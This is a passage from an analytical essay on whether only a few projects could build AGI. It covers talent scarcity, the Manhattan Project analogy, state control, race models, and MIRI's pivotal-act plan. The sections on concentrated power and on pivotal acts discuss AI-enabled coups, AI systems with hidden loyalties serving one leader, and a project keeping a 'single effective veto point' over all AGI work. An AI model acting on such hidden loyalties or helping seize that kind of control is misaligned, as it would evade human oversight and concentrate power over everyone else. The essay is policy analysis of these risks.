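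Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025 looks like evidence for the opposite view. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta's executives called an exaggeration. The *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had made Andrew Tulloch an offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, a description the company disputed. Tulloch, whose $800,000 salary Brockman had worried about in 2016, had since helped to found Thinking Machines Lab. He turned the offer down but joined Meta in October 2025.

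These sums are strong evidence of scarcity, but they also reflect how much Meta was spending on hardware. The company's capital spending in 2025 was around $70 billion, most of it for AI. A researcher who made that equipment 1 per cent more productive would be worth about $700 million a year, so Deitke's reported offer could be a bargain. The same person would be worth far less to a laboratory with a $100 million cluster, which might do well enough with somebody cheaper. High pay at the top therefore doesn't show how good a researcher has to be for a project to succeed at all.

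Scarce research talent can still exclude people. Universities can't match even the industry salaries of 2016, and a rich company can damage a small rival by hiring its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Hiring a rival's staff is the most direct way scarce talent reduces the number of projects. It works best against small companies that depend on a few people, and less well against a laboratory with hundreds of researchers, such as OpenAI, which lost several to Meta in 2025 and carried on.

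### When AI writes the code

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. This reduces the need for one scarce kind of worker, engineers who can turn an idea into a working experiment. A small team that buys access to a good model can now attempt work that once took a much larger group, so a shortage of programmers is becoming a weaker reason to expect that only a few projects could build advanced AI.

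It helps less with choosing which experiments to run, and it may make hardware the scarce resource again. If OpenAI in 2017 had been able to add thousands of tireless programmers to its 55 staff, they would soon have been waiting for its 600 GPUs. People with good judgement about which experiments to run would then be worth even more, which fits Meta's offers.

Whether AI models that do research help shut out rivals depends mostly on who can use the best ones. As long as laboratories sell access to them, followers get nearly the same help as the leader. If a laboratory keeps a much stronger model for its own staff, it gains research capacity that it can't lose to rivals' job offers or to staff leaving to found a competitor. A rival could still steal the model or build its own, but talent would be a more serious barrier than when all of it was human, because the leader would no longer lose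 its advantage whenever a few researchers resigned.

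## The Manhattan Project comparison and expected state control

A laboratory that keeps its staff and secrets from rivals could still lose control of both to its own government. The few-controllers version of the assumption relies on states noticing that AGI is close, deciding that their security depends on it, and then taking over or merging the leading projects, though any of these steps could fail.

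### Watching the leaders

Bostrom noted in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was imminent. He expected this to change once respected scientists took the prospect seriously. In the passage Carrigan quotes, he wrote that any project showing enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized", and that states might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

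The difficulty of the monitoring depends on its purpose. An agency that only wants to track the leading project can watch the few projects with the most resources. To stop all unauthorised work, it would have to find every small group and individual able to make some progress. Bostrom thought this much harder, because AI research needed only a personal computer and people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. Even so, he expected agencies to be able to identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI. A member of Grace's reading group pointed out that, unfortunately, if a government can take over the most successful project more easily than it can ban all of them, it will be tempted to join the race instead of stopping it.

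The leading projects are now easier to track than Bostrom expected, because they train their models in huge data centres and advertise the results, but other projects are harder to find because tens of thousands of people now have the relevant skills.

Bostrom also thought authorities might fail to notice what was happening, for instance if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. Carrigan instead objected that Bostrom's expectation was politically naive, partly because it assumed that technology firms weren't already closely tied to the national security system. If they are, a government may be able to get much of what it wants from them without nationalising them.

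The idea of state control came up among OpenAI's founders in an exchange about theft. On 21 July 2017, according to emails OpenAI published, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and replied with the three-stage path that ended in a government project. He gives no reason for the last stage in the published text. Protection from spies seems a likelier motive than money, since nine days earlier Sutskever had told both men that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware.

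### The atomic bomb as a precedent

The usual model for such a government project is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons as ubiquitous in policy debates. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025, the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

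The philosopher Toby Ord studied the atomic bomb for lessons that might apply to AI and other new technologies. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he calls its development something of a natural experiment, because the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all tried to build a bomb during the Second World War. The left-hand column below uses his figures.

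| | Atomic bomb | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | High-grade uranium ore, about 90 per cent of it under American and British control by 1945 | Advanced chips, mostly from one Taiwanese manufacturer |
| Peak spending in a year | 0.4 per cent of US output, from the government | Equal to more than 1 per cent of US output in 2025, from companies |
| Secrecy | Hidden sites and a ban on publishing key results | Secret methods, but products on public sale |
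| Delay before a second country succeeded | Four years | Four months for a model like OpenAI's o1 |

The comparison works best for the scarce input, which was uranium then and is chips now. The Soviet programme was so short of uranium that the ore it found in defeated Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Ord adds that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control the supply for long. Chips may be easier to control, since a country that can't buy them has to learn one of the world's most difficult manufacturing processes. But thousands of ordinary businesses use AI chips, and a finished model can be copied. As the same member of Grace's group put it, a country that breaks away from a shared nuclear project still has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, while one that leaves a shared AI project might only need to steal "some thumb drives". It would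 still need chips to run the stolen model, but far fewer than it took to train it.

The comparison is much weaker for cost. The American bomb programme cost $1.83 billion, most of it spent in three years. About two thirds went on building plants and only 8 per cent on all the scientific work. No company would have paid for this, because the product had only one possible customer. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent around $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. A lot of that pays for serving customers, and Amazon's share includes warehouses, but it still shows that AI doesn't need government funding. Ord lists major political commitment among the things a bomb required, but AI companies have reached a similar scale without it.

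Wartime secrecy worked less well than its reputation suggests. Soviet spies obtained around 10,000 pages of material, which by common estimates saved their country one to two years. Soviet scientists also inferred in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because well-known physicists' names had disappeared from the journals. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was simply that a bomb was feasible, since no government wants to spend a fortune on something that may not work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima. An AI company likewise reveals what is feasible whenever it releases a product.

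The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. If AI followed the same course, several states would control it. That is consistent with the assumption that only a few actors would control advanced AI, but it doesn't support the assumption that a single one would. Developers have so far copied individual AI models after much shorter delays, but nobody knows whether AGI would spread as quickly.

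When the United States fully committed to building an atomic bomb in 1942, no company was trying to build one, so the government could set up the project itself and hire firms to help. A government that wanted a single AGI project today, by contrast, would have to merge competing companies that already have shareholders, customers and foreign staff.

### When a state would start

Levin and Maas asked in 2020 how anyone could tell that AGI was one Manhattan Project away. Their answer depends on how easily people can divide the remaining work. They argued that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its output on nuclear physics in 1932 and still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the separate tasks were. By 1942 scientists could list them, and money could speed up each one. Levin and Maas used the term "runway" for the corresponding period in AI, when the main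 theory is in place and a huge engineering effort could produce AGI within a few years.

The expected scale of a state sprint to build advanced AI was based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which used about 0.4 per cent of American output at its peak. That share of output was roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. A state that saw such a sprint was possible would expect its rivals to see it too, and might start immediately even if it wasn't sure the science was ready. States can also start far too early, as the American defence research agency DARPA did when it spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on what would now be called AGI.

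Levin and Maas proposed six kinds of evidence that the runway was near:

- a clear list of sub-problems
- a known relationship between resources and results
- a growing role for capital compared with individual talent
- several approaches that teams can try in parallel
- quick feedback from experiments
- unusual behaviour by those with inside information, such as a laboratory that suddenly attracts vastly more money

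The last of these has plainly happened, and researchers now know a good deal about how performance improves with compute. But Levin and Maas assumed that a sprint would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector", so only a few of the richest states could attempt one. Four companies have since spent about five times their figure in a single year. If the runway exists, a state would be joining an effort that companies have already started.

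### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The best-known forecast of a national project is "IV. The Project", an essay in *Situational Awareness*, the series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. He expected the United States government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily.

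His argument is strongest as a conditional. If superintelligence is close and a lead of a few months could decide a war, no government would leave it under the command of a chief executive, who might even be able to use it to overthrow the government. Democracies don't rely on several companies with nuclear arsenals to keep one another in check. A company also couldn't protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, because that would take intensive vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues that secure chips and infrastructure take years to build, so a country that waits until the danger is obvious will have to compete using compromised equipment.

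Aschenbrenner argued that a government doing very little could still change course quickly. His example was Covid, which American officials were still playing down in early 2020, weeks before Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national output. The history of the atomic bomb supports him. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger in 1939, but according to Ord the programme spent only $15 million in its first three years, then more than a hundred times as much in the next three. In 1941 the head of the American committee filed away a British report on how to build a bomb without showing it to his scientists, and a visiting physicist from the British programme had to alert them.

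The forecast is less clear about what would count as a national project. Aschenbrenner said it need not be literal nationalisation, and that the relationship might resemble the one the Department of Defense has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But those companies are managed separately, so two AI laboratories with the same relationship to the government would still be two projects. The history he draws on includes a similar case, the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb and which Boeing built as a private company. State involvement is therefore much more likely than the merger needed to leave a single project.

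His argument from security has a similar gap, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project even though it was a state project with wartime secrecy. Ord guesses that even with that level of security, the key ideas in AI would leak within about two months to two years. A government could probably protect a model better than a start-up can, but a thief who copied the finished model would not need the years that the Soviet Union spent building plants.

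### Why a national project is not inevitable

A technology's importance to the military doesn't by itself lead to a state takeover, although Aschenbrenner called the project inevitable. Armies can't fight without electricity, steel or computers, yet the United States did not put any of these industries under a single secret programme. It buys their products on the open market and guards only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the state oversees most of the process of making them. If AGI is more like electricity, and becomes useful to an army only in combination with secret data, plans and equipment, the government can protect those and let companies make the models.

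This seems right about models that need a lot of adaptation before they are militarily useful. It's less convincing about a system that could plan and carry out a major cyberattack as soon as its training ended, because the product a company sold to everyone would itself be a weapon. Gibbons quotes two experts who say the public release of such a capability has no nuclear parallel.

A takeover could also come too late. If the government becomes alarmed only once AGI exists, several companies may already have it or be a few months away, and seizing the leading company would gain very little. A national project is more plausible if some years pass between the first alarming systems and AGI, and if AGI takes so much computing power that the state can control who has enough. A government might also take control quietly, by sending officials to the main laboratories and asking to be kept informed.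 Outsiders might not notice, which makes the weakest form of the forecast very hard to test.

### What Washington has done

By December 2026 the United States had mostly dealt with several AI companies at once, rather than merging them or taking control of one. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The closest thing to a national programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories to solve scientific problems. The mission leaves the companies under their own management, as does the voluntary accord that the White House reached with leading developers in September 2026.

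The government's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence for Aschenbrenner. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation, accepting the argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That concern is close to the motive Aschenbrenner described. But the Pentagon shut the company out of defence work, which is easier when other companies sell similar models.

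Public ownership has also become a serious topic. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Altman then suggested that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their shares to American public funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A stake of that size would give the public some of the profits but very little control, and it would not change the number of projects.

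Some people want the state to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs should not control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control. The research organisation RAND recommends that the government keep its options open. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), RAND advises the government to gain a better view of leading AI systems and the computing behind them, and to prepare emergency plans.

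Aschenbrenner's forecast of state control could still come true, since he allowed until 2028. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, roughly when he expected it to, but so far this has led to contracts, lawsuits and voluntary promises rather than state control. The American government was similarly slow for three years before it committed to building the bomb, so its restraint in 2026 is fairly weak evidence of how it would act in a crisis. By then, though, it would be dealing with several companies each spending more in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost.

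## The argument that fewer projects would be safer

People who expected a single winner easily came to prefer fewer projects. If the future depended on how careful the winner was, close rivals were dangerous because they might push the winner to be less careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a Future of Humanity Institute technical report. They assumed that the first AI would be very powerful, so their case for fewer projects depends on something close to the single-winner version.

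### How the race model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions lower a team's score, which is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

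The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. If µ is 8, dropping them gains it only an eighth as much as that rise in capability would.

The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues called enmity, or *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with no enmity therefore doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

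Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If every team chooses the same *s* and one team then lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε, that team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which makes the expected loss ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

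With µ and enmity both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five. The risk here depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so halving enmity reduces it as much as halving the number of teams.

Extra teams add no risk in this case as long as *en* stays at or below µ. For example, if µ is 1 and enmity is 0.2, up to five teams can compete without risk. If those five teams were fully hostile, µ would have to be at least 5 for there to be no risk.

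Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks for fully hostile teams:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams | µ = 8, two teams | µ = 8, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
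| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because it lets teams know when cutting corners will benefit them. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on how far behind the runner-up is. If a fully hostile runner-up is 0.3 behind, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

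When teams know only their own capability, five teams can be slightly safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. This happens when µ is above about 7.3 for fully hostile teams, or about 3.8 if enmity is 0.5. At those values the risk with two teams is only about 2.5 per cent and 5 per cent respectively, so this is not much of an argument for having more teams.

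The practical advice was to build trust and encourage teams to merge. Bostrom later drew on the model in a paper about how open AI development should be.

### What a lone team would do

This model assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI totally safe. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it would choose total safety, and its AI would never fail. But if nobody knows how to make AGI safe, a single project could take every known precaution and still cause a disaster.

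The model also covers accidents but not what the winner does with its power. With µ at 1 and no information, two fully hostile teams each have a 25 per cent chance of the outcome they want. If one is shut down, its chance falls to zero and the other's rises to 100 per cent. This removes the risk of an accident, but it doesn't help the team that was shut down or anyone else who fears the winner as much as a disaster.

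More recent models relax some of these assumptions. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled laboratories that divide their computing between customers, capability research and safety research. Going slowly gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, but arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan took the 75 per cent as an input from another group's worked example, so none of these figures is an estimate of the actual danger.

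In Gan's model, a common limit on research lowers the risk to 6 per cent with all three laboratories still running, a far bigger improvement than going from three laboratories to two. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, the risk is still 57 per cent. Without any limit, the risk falls to 12 per cent if arriving early no longer affects who gets the prize. The danger from extra competitors in the model therefore comes mostly from the reward for being first, which would be enormous under the single-winner version.

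*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When there are fewer firms than that, giving each one more resources makes AGI safer. The economists therefore see merit in limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. But they also found that adding a cautious public project could make private firms more careful, so the number of projects isn't all that matters.

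A single firm would not necessarily stop in time either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. If each can immediately see the other stop, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but not much further in several versions of the model. The monopolist keeps going until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk to its own business, and it ignores everyone else's losses.

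In the 2013 model, knowing how close a rival is tempts a team to cut corners, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safe to stop too. When Fudenberg and Koh made stopping hard to detect, they found equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Another two-firm model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), has both an equilibrium in which the firms race at full speed and one in which they pause near a safety threshold. Two projects can therefore be nearly as cautious as one or much more reckless, depending on what they can see of each other and what they expect each other to do.

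### The unilateralist's curse

In the 2013 model, extra teams add no risk if enmity is zero. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave a reason to worry even about projects that all want what is best for everyone. Several people may each be able to take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each forms an honest but fallible opinion about whether it would do good. If the step would do harm, the most optimistic person may still take it, and with more people the highest estimate is more likely to be badly wrong.

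If each of *N* AGI projects has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one takes the step is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 5 per cent error rate, that is 14 per cent for three projects and 64 per cent for twenty. The same arithmetic applies to a pause that works only if every project joins. If each of twenty projects has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 64 per cent of the time.

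One historical example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he at first decided to keep this to himself, and other physicists may have done the same. Once the war began, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and told his colleagues, which started the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

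The curse is weaker when projects make the same mistakes. If all twenty rely on the same flawed safety test, they will all be wrong at the same time, and the chance of a harmful step is close to 5 per cent however many projects there are. AI laboratories hire one another's staff and read much of the same research, so the real figure is probably well below 64 per cent. Projects can also correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting when more of them could take the same step.

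Giving the decision to one project removes the curse, but it leaves nobody to correct that project's errors. Three projects that agree to follow a majority vote do better. If each project is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. If any of the three can act alone, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 14 per cent. The curse is therefore an argument against letting projects act without the others' agreement, and merging them is only one way to prevent that.

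### Concentrated power

The main argument against having a single project is that whoever runs it could become too powerful. OpenAI's founders had the same fear about DeepMind. In its 2024 note on merging western AGI projects, Forethought argued that a merged project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and that fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. With no competitors to keep up with, it could reserve its best systems for itself. It would probably also work more closely with the president, who could not give several projects the same attention.

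The worst outcome would be a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar pointed out that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace those soldiers and officials. They worried about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems with loyalties their makers have hidden, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful models. Rival projects would help with the last two, since they could inspect one another's systems and would have comparable models of their own.

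A government could try to build safeguards into a single project, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by forbidding the project to pay for political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold, because a project with no competitors loses little by abandoning them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* similarly warns that people in authority might remove safeguards once they became inconvenient.

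Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. The 2013 model excludes these effects because it assumes that precautions can only slow a team down.

With a single project, a hidden flaw in the training method could affect every advanced AI in the world. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of producing a dangerously flawed system, and the flaws are independent. With three projects, the chance that all three systems are flawed is only 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 14 per cent. Having more projects is therefore safer if a sound AI can contain a flawed one, but more dangerous if a single flawed AI is enough to cause a catastrophe.

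It is also unclear whether a merger would better protect AI systems from theft. A single project would have fewer separate security systems to defend and would get more government help. But it would be a more attractive target, and hostile states might attack it earlier and harder. If it were larger than all the projects it replaced combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect.

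Forethought tentatively opposed a merger because it expected the added risk from concentrated power to outweigh modest gains in safety. It listed several ways it could be wrong. For example, regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, or somebody might find a reliable way to limit a single project's power.

### Racing or misuse of power

Much of the disagreement is about which danger is larger. Forethought put the chance of doom from misaligned AI at under 10 per cent, a lower estimate than many people in the field give, and acknowledged that it had not modelled the trade-off. Suppose a merger halves the risk that people lose control of AI but adds five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 8 per cent, the merger cuts it by four points, which is less than the five it adds to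 the risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 40 per cent, the merger cuts it by twenty. Two people who agree about a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to have one because they start with different estimates of the risk of losing control.

The argument for fewer projects also depends on how fast one expects takeoff to be. Rival projects can check one another only while they are roughly level. If one project will far surpass the rest within weeks, starting with forty gives little protection against it, and the competition may have made it more reckless. A slow takeoff makes mutual checks more useful and reduces the benefit of a small lead.

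Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the fast case, in which the first project could become a world government in practice. It suggests that this possibility makes a project run by a coalition of democratic governments under a temporary agreement more desirable, because if one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. The recommendation applies only to the fast case, and Forethought did not claim that such a project would be best overall.

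### Would a single project slow down?

The case for fewer projects also assumes that a project without close competitors would use the extra time to be careful. Statements by company leaders give this some support. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined it, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. However, such statements are easy to make, and neither man was describing what he would do as head of the only project.

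A merger of American projects would also leave China as a competitor. Pooling the projects' computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy could slow the merged American project. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

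The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because losing its main competitor did not slow it down. Its scientists had feared a German bomb, and Rotblat left in late 1944 when it became clear that Germany would not build one. The project carried on and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States did have other reasons to continue, since it was still at war with Japan.

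*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether the United States should have a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that such a project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, so its leaders would need to plan from the start for the possibility of giving up the race. Her proposals include a board with legal authority to refuse new training runs, and a way for both leaders and technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. The project would have to show that it was safe to continue before each new stage, and some of its staff would prepare for negotiations with other countries. Having only one project would not by itself create any of these arrangements, and several could also apply to competing companies.

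## Plans in which one leading project ends the danger

Even if a careful project builds AGI first, the world is still in danger, because a careless one may finish a year later. But if one project was going to pull far ahead anyway, it could use its lead to end the race. Strategists at MIRI therefore wanted the winner's first use of its AGI to be stopping anyone else from building a catastrophic one. They called this kind of action a pivotal act.

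### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" comes from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because the danger from AI would be just as great afterwards. Making people far more intelligent might qualify, as might using a limited AGI to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising.

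Yudkowsky compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, good if red and fatal if black. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 per cent to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50 per cent to 51 would be very welcome but would leave the game much as it was.

A pivotal act can work without attacking rivals. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each of them about 27 years of thinking time a day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be working much faster than everyone else.

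Yudkowsky kept the definition strict because he expected people to stretch it. For example, somebody with a grant for AI safety might prefer to write an easy paper on unemployed lorry drivers, and could then argue that unemployment makes countries more hostile to one another, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent.

Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, but researchers wanted a term only for actions that secure a good outcome. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people were now using it for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that a delay can count if someone has a plan for using it. If that plan secures a good future as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI, then six years is enough.

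Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" because it encouraged people to look for single heroic actions. He argued that engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection, not with one strong intervention. This is good advice for a single project, but the layers at one power station don't protect against another station built without them. Kulveit also challenged people to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. Bensinger thought the lack of precedents proved little, since nothing like AGI had existed before.

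### MIRI's plan, worked backwards

The fullest public version of the plan is in MIRI's (2017) December fundraising appeal. MIRI worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely lead there, until it reached something people could do at the time.

MIRI wanted a good long-run future, but thought nobody could yet say with confidence what that would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period to work it out. That period couldn't start while any new AGI project might cause a catastrophe, so somebody first had to end what MIRI called the acute risk period.

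Ending the danger would take some powerful new technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this, and thought a project could use it to automate a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks, just enough to end the danger. The project would need a "minimal aligned AGI" for this.

In that phrase, "minimal" referred to capability, as Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* after some readers took it to mean that developers should do the minimum of alignment work and then release the system. Developers should work as hard as they could on alignment and also build the weakest system that could do the job, because every extra ability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail. Other readers had taken the list as MIRI's plan for itself, so Bensinger explained that it described what MIRI would be least surprised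 to see if things turned out well. MIRI had been trying to build AGI in Yudkowsky's "seed AI" days, but had stopped by then.

To build such a system, a suitable project also needed a technological lead large enough to let it spend a lot of time on safety, and developers who understood how the system solved problems well enough to explain what each part was doing. MIRI thought most approaches to AGI would take several extra years to make safe after the fact, so researchers had to steer towards more understandable designs early on. MIRI's research was meant to help them do this.

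MIRI wrote that the builder of AGI could be anything from a small start-up to a large multinational collaboration, depending partly on how much capital the first systems required. It therefore did not assume that AGI would be expensive, and its plan did not rely on only a few projects being able to build it. MIRI presented the plan only as the most likely route to success and thought the world should also put some resources into less likely ones.

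### A project fit to build it

MIRI called the project it had in mind "operationally adequate" and believed that none yet existed. Yudkowsky described this standard in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like. He first published the document, lightly edited, four and a half years later as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022).

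| Dimension | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | All staff accept secrecy, and people learn only what their work requires |
| Operational security | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Common good | Leaders have a firm commitment to everyone's long-term good and put avoiding disaster first |
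| Alignment mindset | The technical leader can invent new safety measures and has the power to impose them |
| Resources | The project can get things done two years before anyone else |

An adequate board would not object if the technical leaders had a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. The servers would not be connected to outside networks, and guards with security clearances would stand in the server room.

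Yudkowsky thought DeepMind came closest on resources. By his account, its leader, Demis Hassabis, had been trying to build this kind of lead until Musk helped start OpenAI and set off an arms race. But Yudkowsky rated both laboratories very low on alignment mindset, which he considered the hardest quality to get. He wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, though he didn't rule out one under Christiano's technical command. This makes the standard hard for an outsider to apply. A project can test its own security and estimate its own lead, but it could meet the requirement for alignment mindset only if Yudkowsky's judgement of people was right.

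The six dimensions are also a reason against simply merging projects. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a project with tight secrecy joins one with looser secrecy, the combined project has the looser secrecy. He imagined a single global project with vastly more computing power than anyone else, which could spend ten extra years on safety. But he called this "unrealistic" and advised against trying to create it, because it would probably answer to bad leaders and become one more dangerous competitor.

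Even a good project would end up with extraordinary power. Yudkowsky expected the first usable AGI to be too limited to defend against a true superintelligence, or to supervise other AGI projects without tightly restricting them. Its operators would therefore have to keep a "single effective veto point" over everything anyone did with AGI. They could, for example, forbid other people to enhance human intelligence or build a better AI. For AI, this arrangement is very close to Bostrom's singleton. The plan starts from the single-winner version of the assumption and leaves very few people in control, so all the worries about concentrated power apply to it.

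### How long the lead has to be

The plan works only if one suitable project is ahead, its lead is longer than the extra time that safety takes, nothing important leaks, and the project can stop its rivals.

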